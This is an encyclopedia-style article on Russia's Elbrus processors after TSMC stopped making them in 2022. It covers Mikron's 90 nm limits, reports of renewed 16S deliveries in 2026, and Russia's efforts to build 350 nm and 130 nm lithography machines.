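# Elbrus processors after 2022: the move to Russian factories and Russia's plans for its own lithography

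## Elbrus processors and Russian chip factories before 2022

Elbrus is a family of Russian processors that the Moscow company MCST designs for servers, desktop computers and industrial equipment. The name comes from a line of Soviet computers, and MCST, which dates from 1992, descends from the Moscow institute that developed them. The chips go mainly into machines that must meet Russian government security requirements. MCST owns no factory, and until early 2022 the Taiwanese company TSMC made nearly all of its processors. TSMC then stopped working with Russian customers. MCST and the Russian state have since looked for another way to make the processors, either at the Mikron factory in Zelenograd near Moscow, in new Russian factories with Russian equipment, or abroad again.

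### How a design becomes a chip

A processor starts as a description of its logic. Engineers turn this into a layout, which shows where every transistor and wire lies in each layer of the chip. A company without its own factory then sends the layout to a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Engineers call this handover tape-out. The foundry's factory, or fab, needs a set of photomasks for the design. These are plates that carry the circuit pattern, with at least one for each patterned layer.

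*Microelectronics in Russia*, a report by Saakyan, Siraev and Shamilovsky from the consultancy Yakov & Partners, describes how silicon is made into chips. A supplier slices a crystalline silicon cylinder into thin wafers, 100 to 300 mm across. The fab coats a wafer with insulating and conducting material and then with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through the photomask to transfer the pattern to the film. The fab develops the film, uses gases or chemicals to remove the material it no longer covers, and treats the exposed silicon with boron or arsenic ions to change how it conducts. The fab repeats these steps for each layer, then cuts the wafer into 100 to 1,000 chips. Each chip is then packaged in a case with electrical contacts and tested.

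In *Путешествие к центру микроэлектроники* ("Journey to the Centre of Microelectronics"), Irina Korotova, a lead process engineer at Mikron, told the trade journalist Ковалевский (2018) that a wafer there went through about 300 operations over three to four months. After every lithography step, staff checked the line widths and the alignment with the layer below. If either was off, they stripped the film and repeated the step. One wafer held enough chips for a day's supply of Moscow metro cards, and a single hair on it could ruin an hour's supply.

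Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing by a process node, such as 90 nm or 28 nm (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The number once matched a dimension on the chip and is now only a label, but a smaller number still means a denser chip. *Microelectronics Stands at the Crossroads* (Razumovskaya, 2011) states that leading manufacturers reached 90 nm in 2002 and 22 nm in 2011. Two Elbrus chips show the effect of a smaller node. *Russian Microprocessors of the Elbrus Architecture Series for Servers and Supercomputers*, a conference presentation by Kim, Bychkov and colleagues (2015), lists the four-core Elbrus-4S at 380 square millimetres, made at 65 nm. The Elbrus-8S, made at 28 nm, fits eight cores into 321 square millimetres and has five times the peak speed.

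A chip designed for one fab can't simply be made at another, even at the same node, because each fab has its own design rules (how thin a wire may be, how close two wires may run) and the layout is drawn to fit them. TSMC made an earlier MCST processor, the Elbrus-2S+, on a 90 nm process with ten layers of metal wiring, while Mikron's standard 90 nm process has seven. Urusov (2023) argued in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* that moving a chip from TSMC to another manufacturer is only marginally easier than developing a new one. A company that loses its foundry therefore keeps its architecture and software but has to redo much of the physical design, pay for new photomasks and test the chip again.

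### The Elbrus line

MCST has about 450 employees, 340 of them in research and development, according to 2025 slides by its deputy development director, Konstantin Trushkin (*Создание решений на платформе Эльбрус и ОС Нейтрино*). The company designs the processor architecture, chips and motherboards, and writes the compilers and an operating system.

Conventional modern processors, such as those from Intel and AMD, determine in hardware which instructions they can execute at the same time as a program runs. For Elbrus, the compiler does this beforehand and packs up to 25 operations into one wide instruction. Elbrus processors can also run software written for Intel-compatible chips by translating it on the fly, which reduces speed by about 20% according to MCST's own figures. A special mode uses hardware tags to catch programs that access memory without permission.

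The table gives peak single-precision (32-bit) performance in GFLOPS, or billions of arithmetic operations a second. The years come from MCST's timeline. For at least the 4S, 8S and 8SV, they are the years of the first samples, not of the first sales.

| Model | Year | Cores | Clock | Node | Manufacturer | Peak (GFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbrus-4S | 2013 | 4 | 0.8 GHz | 65 nm | TSMC | 50 |
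| Elbrus-2SM | 2014 (announced) | 2 | – | 90 nm | Mikron (extent disputed) | – |
| Elbrus-8S | 2015 | 8 | 1.3 GHz | 28 nm | TSMC | 250 |
| Elbrus-8SV | 2018 | 8 | 1.5 GHz | 28 nm | TSMC | 576 |
| Elbrus-16S | 2021–22 | 16 | 2.0 GHz | 16 nm | TSMC | about 1,500 |
| Elbrus-2S3 | 2021–22 | 2 | 2.0 GHz | 16 nm | TSMC | 192 |
| Elbrus-32S | planned for 2025 | 32 | – | 7 nm or finer | none named | – |

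English-language outlets often keep the Cyrillic letters, so the 16S also appears as the 16C and the 8SV as the 8CB. Outside reports agree with MCST about the manufacturer. AnandTech's *Russia’s Elbrus 8CB Microarchitecture* names TSMC as the manufacturer of the 8SV, on 28 nm, and Evertiq's *Russian tech firm launches Raspberry Pi competitor* names TSMC as the manufacturer of the 2S3, on 16 nm.

The peak figures come from multiplying the number of cores by the clock speed and by the operations each core can perform per clock cycle. The 8SV has 8 cores running at 1.5 GHz, each performing up to 48 operations per cycle, which gives 576 billion operations per second. The 16S also performs up to 48 operations per core per cycle, but it has 16 cores running at 2 GHz, which gives 1.5 trillion. The 16 nm process made both the extra cores and the faster clock easier to achieve. Real programs fall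 short of these peaks whenever the compiler cannot find enough operations to fill the wide instructions.

The 16S was to be MCST's first processor for large modern servers. Tom's Hardware's *Russian Company Tapes Out 16-Core Elbrus CPU* described a 110-watt chip with 12 billion transistors that supports up to 4 terabytes of memory and has hardware support for virtualization (running several separate systems on one machine, as cloud providers do).

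The 16S is slow compared with the accelerators that do most AI computing. When the first sample appeared, Tom's Hardware listed its speed in double precision (64-bit numbers) as 0.75 trillion operations a second, compared with 2.3 trillion for the fastest ordinary processors of the day and 9.7 trillion for the fastest graphics processors. Those graphics processors were about 13 times as fast as the 16S, and newer accelerators have since overtaken them. The gap is probably larger for AI, since neural networks mostly run on shorter numbers, for which accelerators have dedicated circuits. *Российская платформа Эльбрус, её возможности и экосистема решений*, a set of undated slides by MCST's Alexei Mukhin, lists such circuits as an improvement of the seventh Elbrus generation, while the 16S belongs to the sixth.

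That seventh generation includes the Elbrus-32S. Shilov reports in *Russian Chipmaker Preps to Develop 32-Core Elbrus Processors* that the Ministry of Industry and Trade put its development out to tender in late 2020 for about 7.49 billion roubles (then $98.7 million). The ministry asked for 32 cores, at least 64 MB of cache, at least 170 GB a second of memory bandwidth, circuits for AI work, and a node of 7 nm or finer. Shilov names no foundry, but TSMC was the natural candidate because it had made every earlier Elbrus at 65 nm and below and had processes down to 5 nm. Mukhin's later slides give a looser target of "no more than 16 nm" for the whole seventh generation.

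### What Russian fabs could make

Mikron, a Soviet-era chipmaker that now belongs to the Element group, had the most advanced working production line in Russia. In March 2010 it secured the 90 nm process of the French-Italian company STMicroelectronics under an agreement with the state technology investor Rusnano. According to Razumovskaya, the investment was 16.5 billion roubles (about $590 million at the time), and 50 companies from 12 countries took part. The suppliers included the Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of lithography machines, and the American equipment maker Applied Materials.

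The equipment for Mikron's 90 nm line was more or less ready by the end of 2012, but small volumes and scarce funding delayed the transfer of the technology, according to ZeptoBars' *Mikron 1663RU1* (2015), which examines a Mikron memory chip under the microscope. The chip was Mikron's first 90 nm product to reach commercial customers, about five years after the licence.

By 2018 Mikron had serial production at 180 and 90 nm, Korotova told Ковалевский. Most of its output was 180 nm chips for transport cards, bank cards, passports and identification tags. The fab processed about 1,000 wafers a month, and Mikron hoped to reach 3,000 eventually. Mikron had also made 65 nm prototypes, reportedly starting in 2013, but it reportedly never sold a product on that process. In May 2022, Interfax's *Elbrus processors developer preparing to transfer production to Zelenograd's Mikron from Taiwan* (2022)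 still gave Mikron's technology as 180 to 90 nm. MCST's newest processors were at 16 nm, several generations ahead. Even the Elbrus-4S of 2013 needed a finer process than any Mikron sold.

To make chips below 45 nm, Mikron would have needed a new factory rather than a few more machines. It works with 200 mm wafers, while production below 45 nm requires 300 mm wafers and lithography machines to match, as Saakyan and colleagues point out. Practically all of Mikron's existing equipment was imported. Korotova said that the company had bought it new from the manufacturers, and that she saw almost no complete Russian machines on offer, only separate parts. A fab with imported equipment depends on foreign firms for service and spare parts long after the purchase. American restrictions in 2016 made the equipment at Angstrem, another Zelenograd chipmaker, much harder to maintain, according to Urusov.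 Russia also had no mass production of silicon wafers in the sizes its fabs used, and its photomask makers relied on imported glass and tools.

Saakyan and colleagues estimated, partly from interviews with people in the industry, that Russian fabs produced 8,000 wafers a month in 2022 at 90 nm and coarser nodes. The installed equipment could have produced 26,000, and Russian industry needed about 30,000. Most of the unused capacity was at NM-Tech and Crocus Nano Electronics. For chips below 45 nm, which include every Elbrus since the 8S, the consultants estimated demand from Russian manufacturers at less than 1,000 wafers a month. A fab for such chips costs billions of dollars and can recover that cost only at high volume, and MCST and its Russian competitors together could not have ordered enough wafers.

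### The Elbrus-2SM

MCST had tried to move to a Russian fab once before, when no sanctions on its foundry forced it to. In 2014 it announced the Elbrus-2SM, a two-core processor that Mikron would make at 90 nm. The design goal was modest, since TSMC had been making the two-core Elbrus-2S+ at the same node since about 2012.

Accounts differ on whether Mikron put Elbrus processors into serial production. Asked in 2018 which products used the 90 nm process, Korotova named Elbrus processors first, and added that Mikron gave them copper wiring instead of the aluminium it used at 180 nm. She is a first-hand witness, but she gave neither a model nor a quantity. According to a rival account that has circulated since, quality problems kept the 2SM from entering serial production at Mikron, and TSMC made the processor instead.

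The other evidence suggests that the 2SM was made in small numbers. If the memory chip that ZeptoBars examined in July 2015 was Mikron's first commercial 90 nm product, no 2SM had reached commercial customers before it. Two months later, Kim and colleagues' presentation of MCST's products covered the TSMC-made 2S+ and 4S but not the 2SM. The 2SM is also missing from the processor line-up in Trushkin's 2025 slides. These omissions prove nothing alone, because an audience interested in supercomputers would have had little use for a two-core chip.

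The two versions may be compatible. Besides its mass products, Mikron ran about 50 wafers a month of small batches and one-off orders, many for research projects. A 200 mm wafer has room for roughly 80 chips the size of the 2S+, so a few wafers would have been enough to make Korotova's answer true without amounting to serial production. Nobody has documented a steady supply of Elbrus processors from Mikron. The 2SM is therefore weak evidence that Mikron could take over from TSMC, even at a node it had already mastered for memory.

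### The schedule at the start of 2022

MCST's plans still depended on foreign fabs. Tom's Hardware reported that the company had the 16S running MCST's own version of Linux on a prototype server and expected the chip to be ready for mass production by late 2021. MCST had allowed about half a year between first samples and production for the 8S and 8SV, and it allowed longer for the 16S, which used a new node. It planned to finish developing the 32S by the end of 2025. Russia had no fab that could make the 16S or the 32S; its best line was at 90 nm, according to 3DTested's *Russia's CPU Substitution Plan Hits a Snag*. Both dates therefore depended on a foundry that stopped working with Russian companies at the end of February 2022, according to ICT.Moscow's *Elbrus Processor Developer to Transfer Production from Taiwan to Russia* (2022).

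## 2022 to 2026: the loss of TSMC, the Mikron plan and the return to a foreign factory

### The cut-off and Taiwan's export rules

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and TSMC stopped supplying its Russian customers almost immediately. That month the United States banned exports to Russia of any chip made with American equipment or intellectual property, even in factories outside the United States. Urusov points out that companies breaking this rule risked secondary sanctions, which punish firms in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned one.

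Taiwan then added its own restrictions in two steps. On 6 April its Bureau of Foreign Trade issued a list of 57 controlled items for Russia (Tsai and Chen, 2022, *Taiwan Issues List of Russia-related Export Controls*). Exporters without a licence had to sign a customs affidavit that their shipment contained none of these items. On 1 June the Ministry of Economic Affairs published a wider list. It also covered Belarus, which could have helped Russia get round the ban, according to Kyiv Independent's *Taiwan bans exports of all high-tech chips to Russia, Belarus*.

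The June list set limits low enough to exclude almost any modern processor. According to Thubron's *Taiwan export ban limits Russia and Belarus*, the main limits were a clock speed below 25 MHz, no more than 144 pins (electrical contacts) and fewer than 5 billion arithmetic operations a second. The list also limited how many bits the arithmetic unit could handle at once. Thubron puts the ban at anything wider than 32 bits and Urusov at 32 bits or more, but Elbrus, a 64-bit design, is over the limit either way. The Elbrus-16S exceeds the clock limit 80 times over and the performance limit about 300 times, and even the Elbrus-4S of 2013 exceeds the performance limit tenfold.

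Maksut Shadayev, Russia's minister of digital development, said later in 2022 that foreign manufacturers had refused to fill Russian orders and had withheld processors they had already made. According to 3DTested, Russian companies supplied only 15,000 PCs and 8,000 servers that year with processors from the Elbrus line or from Baikal Electronics, the other Russian company that designs server processors. Shadayev's quoted remarks do not include the number or models of the withheld chips, so it is unclear how many Elbrus processors remained abroad, which matters for interpreting the reports of new deliveries in 2026.

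### The talks with Mikron

According to ICT.Moscow, Konstantin Trushkin, then MCST's deputy general director for marketing, described two options in April 2022, either moving production to Mikron or setting up a separate Elbrus company with no connection to MCST. The second option was presumably a way to order from foreign factories under a name that wasn't on any sanctions list.

By 30 May MCST was negotiating with Mikron. According to Interfax, Trushkin told the newspaper RBC that Russian factories could make "decent processors" for critical information infrastructure and information security. But an unnamed source in the IT market told RBC that the move would take at least a year and several billion roubles, and that the resulting chips would suit "at best" thin clients (simple terminals that load their software from a server), cash registers and some custom equipment. The source did not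 expect Russian 28 nm production or a deal with another foreign factory in the near future.

### Why Mikron could not make the 16S

The 16S was too large for a 90 nm process, and the transistor density of the older Elbrus-8S gives a rough idea of how much too large. Maxim Gorshenin's 2021 slides on MCST's processors give no area for the 16S, which has 12 billion transistors, but they list the 8S with about 3.5 billion. The *MCST* entry in CPU Graveyard, an online collection of chip photographs, lists the 8S at about 330 square millimetres, close to the 321 that Kim and colleagues reported. That works out to about 10.6 million transistors per square millimetre at 28 nm.

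If a transistor's length and width both grow in proportion to the node number, its area grows with the square of that number:

- Increase in area from 28 to 90 nm: (90 / 28)² ≈ 10.3
- Density at 90 nm: 10.6 million / 10.3 ≈ 1.03 million transistors per square millimetre
- Area of the 16S at 90 nm: 12,000 million / 1.03 million ≈ 11,700 square millimetres

A lithography machine can expose an area of at most about 26 by 33 mm at once, or 858 square millimetres. The 16S would need nearly 14 times that area. A square chip of that size would measure about 108 mm on each side, and only one would fit on the 200 mm wafers Mikron uses.

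The node number is only a label, so the scaling is approximate, but a real 90 nm processor gives nearly the same answer. Intel's Prescott Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors on about 112 square millimetres, and at that density the 16S would cover about 10,800 square millimetres. Even if both estimates were double the true figure, the chip would still be more than six times too large.

MCST would have had to design a processor with fewer cores and less cache memory for Mikron, in addition to the new layout, photomasks and tests that any change of foundry requires. The largest possible 90 nm chip would hold about 880 million transistors, and the 16S uses about 750 million for each core, including the core's share of the cache and controllers.

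The new chip would also have run more slowly, because larger transistors take longer to switch and use more power. Trushkin's 2025 slides list the 90 nm Elbrus-2S+ at 0.5 GHz and the 16 nm Elbrus-2S3 at 2 GHz. If MCST had managed to fit two of the 16S's cores onto a 90 nm chip by removing cache, at 0.5 GHz they would have peaked at 48 billion operations a second, one thirty-second of the 16S's figure. The RBC source's talk of terminals and cash registers therefore seems about right.

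### What came of the talks

There is no public evidence that Mikron put an Elbrus processor into serial production after 2022, and no known report mentions samples. Trushkin's 2025 slides show the processors MCST had developed since 2013, all of them at 65, 28 or 16 nm. A 90 nm chip from Mikron would have belonged there if MCST had wanted equipment makers to build products around it. Mikron could still have made a small batch for a military customer without announcing it. The earlier attempt with the Elbrus-2SM also left little public record, and it came before sanctions made Mikron's equipment harder to maintain.

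MCST also hoped to have its processors made in Russia at a future 28 nm fab. 3DTested's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030* describes such a fab as the way to make processors fast enough for Russian companies.

### The 16S and 32S from 2021 to 2025

MCST had engineering samples of the 16S when it lost its foundry, and Gorshenin's slides label the chip's benchmark results as coming from one. Even on MCST's original schedule, TSMC would have had only a few months to mass-produce the chip before it stopped manufacturing for MCST. Neither company has said how many 16S processors TSMC made before then, or whether any were among the stranded orders.

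Little is public about 2023 and 2024. Mukhin's slides probably date from those years. They describe version 17 of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, as still in development for Elbrus, while Trushkin's 2025 slides list it as finished. Mukhin shows the 16S as an existing product under 2021 or 2022 and does not mention a factory.

Mukhin's roadmap lists the planned Elbrus-32S under "2025 …", with no end date. Relaxing the requirement from 7 nm to 16 nm probably affected the design as well. In 2021 Gorshenin had described MCST's next large processor as a chip of 32 to 64 cores, with about 30 billion transistors on 600 square millimetres at 7 nm or finer. By the same scaling as before, 30 billion transistors at 16 nm would take up about 920 square millimetres, slightly more than a lithography machine can expose at once. MCST would have had to simplify the processor or divide it between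 several chips.

Trushkin's 2025 slides omit the 32S, but they present finished technology, so the omission does not mean that MCST had cancelled the processor. However, the original deadline, the end of 2025, passed with no report of a sample, and by December 2026 MCST had not named a foundry or a firm new date.

The two-core 2S3 fared somewhat better. Trushkin showed five circuit boards built around it, including one for robots and onboard systems that runs the processor at up to 1.6 GHz instead of 2 GHz. MCST's partners must have had some chips to develop these boards. TSMC could have supplied them before the cut-off, and a few dozen would have been enough.

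### Missed orders and new managers

MCST's management eventually lost control of the company because of the processor shortage. In November 2024 the business daily Vedomosti reported missed deadlines on state defence orders and the Interior Ministry's trouble replacing its servers with Elbrus-based ones. The Russian news site www1.ru, which relays that report, adds that in autumn 2024 MCST had come under the external management of a competitor, ELVEES, which designs the Skif processors for mobile devices. According to www1.ru's *"Elbrus" is back in service*, the Ministry of Industry and Trade imposed the arrangement because MCST had no new batches of processors.

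External management ended by the end of 2025, in preparation for a sale of the company. On 23 January 2026 Andrei Pimenov, previously the director of marketing and public relations at ELVEES, became chief executive, replacing Alexander Kim, who had run MCST since 1992. The first reports of new deliveries came a few months later, which is consistent with new management reopening contact with customers, but no source connects Pimenov with a new factory.

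### The reported return in June 2026

On 19 June 2026 CNews' *В России реанимировано производство «железа» на «Эльбрусах»* (2026) reported that MCST had resumed production and was again delivering the 2S3 and 16S to Russia. The Russian technology outlet cited four unnamed sources, two at electronics manufacturers and two senior managers at microelectronics companies. They said the processors were being made in a "friendly country", the Russian term for a state that has not joined the sanctions, but did not name the country or the factory. One source said MCST had resumed work with electronics manufacturers in the spring and was ready to supply them with processors to adapt to their devices.

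The volumes come from other sites' accounts of the story. Www1.ru reports thousands of 16S and dozens of 2S3 processors, and adds that MCST did not comment. A user in *Эльбрусы снова делают* (2026), a discussion on the Russian forum Linux.org.ru, quotes a digest with the same numbers. According to the digest, CNews thought the deliveries did not yet look like a full return to mass production. These accounts all go back to the same four people, so their agreement does not make the numbers more reliable.

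By the scaling used above, the 16S should measure roughly 370 square millimetres at 16 nm, so a 300 mm wafer would hold about 150 of them. Several thousand working chips would then take a few tens of wafers, which is a small but plausible order for a foundry. The delivery of dozens of 2S3 chips is harder to explain, because the 2S3 is almost certainly smaller and a single wafer should yield well over 150. Such a small delivery looks more like samples or leftover stock than the start of serial production, unless most of the chips were still waiting to be packaged or shipped.

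Chips that TSMC made before the cut-off could account for the 16S deliveries too. There is a precedent with Baikal processors. In 2024 Vasily Shpak, a deputy minister of industry and trade, announced that supplies of them had resumed. TrendForce's *Russia Reportedly Resumes Baikal-S Processor Production Despite Sanctions* (2024) reported this as a restart of production, but the deliveries included chips that had been stuck abroad. This explanation could cover all the Elbrus deliveries only if CNews's sources, who spoke explicitly of production in a friendly country, were mistaken.

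Nobody has publicly said which country would make the chips. One user in the Linux.org.ru discussion asked which country outside American control, apart from China, had 16 nm technology. A Chinese foundry would take a serious risk by making them. Urusov recalls that in March 2022 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, threatened to essentially shut down SMIC, China's largest foundry, if it supplied Russia. That October, the United States barred its companies and citizens from helping Chinese firms make chips at 16 nm and below. Urusov concluded in 2023 that Chinese firms would probably comply with the sanctions.

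The technical obstacle is smaller than it was in 2022, since MCST has had four years to rework its designs for another foundry. MCST also owns its architecture, while Baikal depends on licences from the British company ARM, and British sanctions forbid ARM to renew or extend them. However, the 2S3 contains graphics circuits from another British company, Imagination, and MCST would need versions of those for any new process.

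Frontier India's *Mystery Surrounds Reported Return of Russian-Made Elbrus Chips* (2026) urges caution because the report relies on unnamed sources and has no official confirmation. It also argues that MCST would have good reason to stay silent if the report were true, since naming the factory would expose it to sanctions. MCST's refusal to comment is therefore weak evidence for or against the report.

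In July the equipment maker Sitronics announced prototype servers with two 16S processors each, intended for critical information infrastructure. CNews' *Sitronics Group разработала опытные образцы высокопроизводительного сервера на базе российского процессора «Эльбрус-16С»* (2026) gives the clock speed as up to 2 GHz, which MCST had planned from the start. The announcement lends some support to the June story, since a company is unlikely to develop a server around a processor it does not expect to be able to buy. However, a few prototypes need only a handful of chips, and CNews' account of the announcement does not include when or where the chips were made.

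Together, the reports make it likely that more 16S processors reached Russia in 2026 than before, but it is unproven whether a new factory made them. The foundry's name or a manufacturing date on a chip from one of the new batches would settle the question.

Even several thousand processors would meet only a small part of the demand. Stanislav Poplavsky, director of strategic development at the Russian equipment maker Fplus, estimated that about 97% of the equipment in government agencies runs on Intel processors and another 2% on AMD's. He said uncertainty about volumes had kept the regulator from encouraging agencies to buy Russian electronics. MCST also has a project for a network of regional control centres for the security agencies, and www1.ru expects the project to need about a million Russian chips.

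### The Elbrus in the Soyuz-5 rocket

On 28 September 2026 Russian media, citing Dmitry Bakanov, the head of the space agency Roscosmos, reported that an eight-core Elbrus had flown in the control system of Soyuz-5, Russia's newest launch vehicle. Bakanov said the developers had designed the computer and its software specially for the rocket, and that the new system used less power and moved data faster (Dexter, *Новейшая российская ракета «Союз-5» получила 8-ядерный процессор «Эльбрус»*, 2026). The flight took place on 30 April (Interfax, *Next launch of Soyuz-5 launch vehicle set for 2nd half of 2027*, 2026).

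Vedomosti's *«Союз-5» получил российский восьмиядерный процессор «Эльбрус»* (2026) adds that two rockets due to fly in 2027 are to use the same processors. The schedule Roscosmos gave in May had only one Soyuz-5 launch in 2027, with the next in 2028. Either the schedule has since changed or at least one of the two rockets is not a Soyuz-5.

Neither Bakanov's reported remarks nor the coverage of them mentions where the processor was made. MCST's known eight-core Elbrus processors are the 8S and 8SV, both of which TSMC made at 28 nm. Mikron could not have made the 8S on its 90 nm line, where the chip would cover about 3,400 square millimetres, four times the area a lithography machine can expose at once. CNews's June story about a friendly country concerned only the 2S3 and 16S. The rocket flew seven weeks before that story, and its builders must have had the processor well before the launch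 to test the control system. The simplest explanation is that TSMC made the processor before March 2022, since a rocket needs only a few.

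## 2021 to 2026: building lithography machines in Russia

Russian fabs depend on foreign lithography machines, whose resolution limits which chips the fabs can make. Since 2021 the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC) has been developing Russian machines under state contracts. By December 2026 it was selling a 350 nm machine and had a 130 nm prototype. MCST designed its newest finished Elbrus processors for 16 nm.

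### How projection lithography works

A lithography machine holds the photomask above a lens and the wafer below it. The lens projects the mask's pattern onto the wafer, usually at a quarter or a fifth of its original size. Each exposure covers only a small rectangle, called a field, so a motorised table moves the wafer from one field to the next until the machine has exposed them all. For each later layer, the machine detects marks from earlier layers and aligns the new pattern with them. Engineers call the remaining alignment error overlay.

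A stepper exposes the whole field at once. A scanner lights only a narrow strip and sweeps it across the field by moving the mask and wafer together, so its lens needs to be nearly perfect only across that strip.

Light spreads out as it passes through the openings in the mask, and it spreads more widely the finer the pattern is. The lens has to collect enough of this light to reproduce the pattern, which leads to the resolution formula:

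smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The smallest feature here means half the distance from one line to the next in a row of evenly spaced lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but water between the lens and the wafer raises the limit. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the photoresist and how light falls on the mask. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and production becomes harder as k1 approaches that limit.

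The values in this table are typical of the industry and are not ZNTC's specifications.

| Light source | k1 | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 nm lamp or solid-state laser | 0.60 | 0.63 | 348 nm |
| 248 nm excimer laser | 0.40 | 0.75 | 132 nm |
| 193 nm excimer laser with water immersion | 0.28 | 1.35 | 40 nm |

The last machine is good enough for the 28 nm node, where the finest wires are about 45 nm wide. A better lens alone would not bring the first machine to 130 nm, because even with the lens and k1 of the second row, 365 nm light would print nothing finer than about 195 nm. ASML changed its light sources for the same reason. It used 365 nm lamps for 350 nm and coarser nodes, 248 nm lasers from 250 nm, and 193 nm lasers from 130 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool*.

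### Imported machines and the state's targets

A Russian fab's node depends on the lithography machines it has been able to import, which print much finer features than any Russian-made machine can. Mikron and Angstrem work at 250 to 90 nm on ASML's PAS 5500 machines, which Tom's Hardware says were smuggled into the country. heise's *Chip production* cites Dutch media reports that Russian chipmakers have bought obsolete ASML machines from China.

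In 2025 Tom's Hardware reported a government roadmap for domestic production at 90 nm by the end of 2025, 28 nm by 2027 and 14 nm by 2030. The article did not name the document behind these dates, so it is unclear how binding they were. The 28 nm target was three years earlier than in the national programme of 2022, which Tom's Hardware had described as aiming for 28 nm by 2030.

Mikron had run a 90 nm process on imported machines for years, so the first target makes sense only if it refers to Russian equipment. In that case the government missed it, and nine months after the deadline the Ministry of Industry and Trade was still looking for a company to develop a 90 nm machine.

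### The 350 nm machine

ZNTC developed its first lithography machine with the Belarusian company Planar. The machine had passed official inspections by early 2025, and in April 2026 ZNTC's chief executive, Anatoly Kovalev, announced that it was on sale, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production*.

The machine uses a solid-state laser instead of the mercury lamp found in older 350 nm machines. ZNTC has not disclosed the wavelength. Tom's Hardware points out that solid-state lasers can work at around 365 nm, which would fit the first row of the table.

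In September 2026 Dexter, a news writer at the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that ZNTC's machine has an exposure field of 22 by 22 mm and processes up to 63 150 mm wafers an hour, or 43 200 mm wafers. The basic version costs 392 million roubles before tax. A version with extended service and five more years of warranty costs 561 million. Dexter adds that comparable foreign machines cost 40 to 60% more. ZNTC needs about 18 months to build a machine after the customer pays half the price in advance.

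Unnamed sources close to the company and the ministry told CNews in September that ZNTC would deliver the first serial machine in December 2026 to Mapper, a Moscow company owned by the state corporation Rostec. The second is to go to a company in the Element group, which also owns Mikron. The Element order had been known since September 2025. ZNTC declined to comment, and neither Mapper nor Element replied. Dmitry Kalbazov, a ZNTC production manager, had said at a trade fair earlier in the year that ZNTC had two commercial contracts, which at least supports the number of orders. No delivery had been announced by early December.

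Mapper makes microscopic mechanical sensors, not processors, on 100 mm wafers and takes part in a project to produce infrared detectors for drones and thermal cameras. It can process up to 5,000 wafers a year, and ZNTC's machine could expose one layer on all of them in about 80 hours, even at the speed given for larger wafers. The order is a useful trial of the machine in a working fab, but it won't show whether the machine can handle the volume of a busy fab.

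A fab like Mikron could use the machine to print the layers of a 90 nm chip that have coarser lines, such as the upper wiring. That would free some time on the imported machines, but the fab would still need them for the finest layers of every chip.

### The 130 nm machine

The Ministry of Industry and Trade signed the contract for the 130 nm machine on 2 December 2021, almost three months before the invasion of Ukraine. According to CNews, which examined the contract documents in November 2026, the price is 5.55 billion roubles and the deadline is 31 December 2026. Dexter's September article put the development cost at 5.7 billion. The contract calls for a stepper with light sources at 193 and 248 nm. The machine takes wafers of up to 200 mm, the size Mikron uses. Planar is again ZNTC's partner.

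The light source was a large part of the work. An excimer laser sends electrical pulses through a gas mixture, in this case containing argon and fluorine. The atoms briefly form molecules that can exist only in an excited state and emit ultraviolet light as they break apart. ZNTC had two prototype lasers when the ministry accepted the third stage of the project on 7 August 2026, and CNews reported that both work at 193 nm. There has been no similar report of a 248 nm laser.

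A 193 nm laser makes sense for this machine because, with the table's lens aperture of 0.75, it reaches 130 nm at a k1 of about 0.5. That is easier to achieve than the 0.4 a 248 nm laser needs. The same laser could also be used in a later machine, where a lens aperture of 0.85 and a k1 of 0.4 would give a resolution of about 91 nm.

ZNTC had to notify the ministry by 11 March 2026 that the third stage was ready, and the work was due on 31 March. It gave notice on 10 July, four months late, and the ministry demanded a penalty of 138.97 million roubles. Kovalev told CNews that foreign suppliers had caused the delay because the European Union had sanctioned ZNTC, but that the whole project would finish on time. His explanation suggests that the machine still depends on foreign parts or materials, at least during development. ZNTC may therefore find it hard to put the machine into series production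 even if the prototype works.

On 28 September Anton Alikhanov, the minister of industry and trade, said the lasers had passed their tests and that only the United States and Japan also made lasers of this class. He said acceptance tests of the complete machine would begin that autumn and finish by the end of the year (РИА Новости, *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров*, 2026). The same day Denis Manturov, the first deputy prime minister, told an industry forum that Russia and Belarus had built the prototype (Dexter, *Россия и Белоруссия совместно создали литограф для производства 130-нанометровых чипов*, 2026). Both officials are responsible for the programme, and neither gave a measured result such as the finest line printed, the overlay or the number of wafers an hour.

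In November the project was still unfinished. According to the contract documents, engineers were adjusting a laser prototype at the NM-Tech fab in Zelenograd and the stepper itself at ZNTC. ZNTC built two lasers, so the stepper may still have had one. By early December, nobody had published the results of the acceptance tests.

ZNTC plans to start serial deliveries in 2027, which looks too early. Its 350 nm machine took nearly two years to get from official inspections to the first planned delivery. If the 130 nm machine also takes 18 months to build, a customer who paid in January 2027 would receive it in the middle of 2028 and then have to install it and adapt its processes. Shilov (2026), in *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool*, considers volume production unlikely before 2029, which is more plausible.

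Even then, the machine would not free Elbrus from imported equipment, since even the old Elbrus-2S+ needs a 90 nm process.

### The 90 nm machine

Alikhanov also said in September that the ministry had finished the specification for a 90 nm scanner and was choosing a contractor, but no choice had been announced by early December. If the 130 nm project meets its deadline, it will have taken five years from contract to acceptance. At the same pace, a contract signed in 2027 would produce an accepted 90 nm prototype in 2032. ZNTC's experience and the existing laser could shorten this, but a scanner is mechanically harder to build than a stepper because the mask and wafer have to move in sync during exposure.

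A conventional 28 nm machine would also need to use water immersion and 300 mm wafers. ZNTC has not announced a machine that uses either.

### Electron-beam machines

Electron-beam lithography draws the pattern directly on the photoresist with a narrow beam of electrons. It produces fine lines without an expensive set of photomasks, but a single beam has to draw every shape in turn, so it is far too slow for mass production. Fabs use these machines for prototypes, for small batches and to make the photomasks for ordinary lithography.

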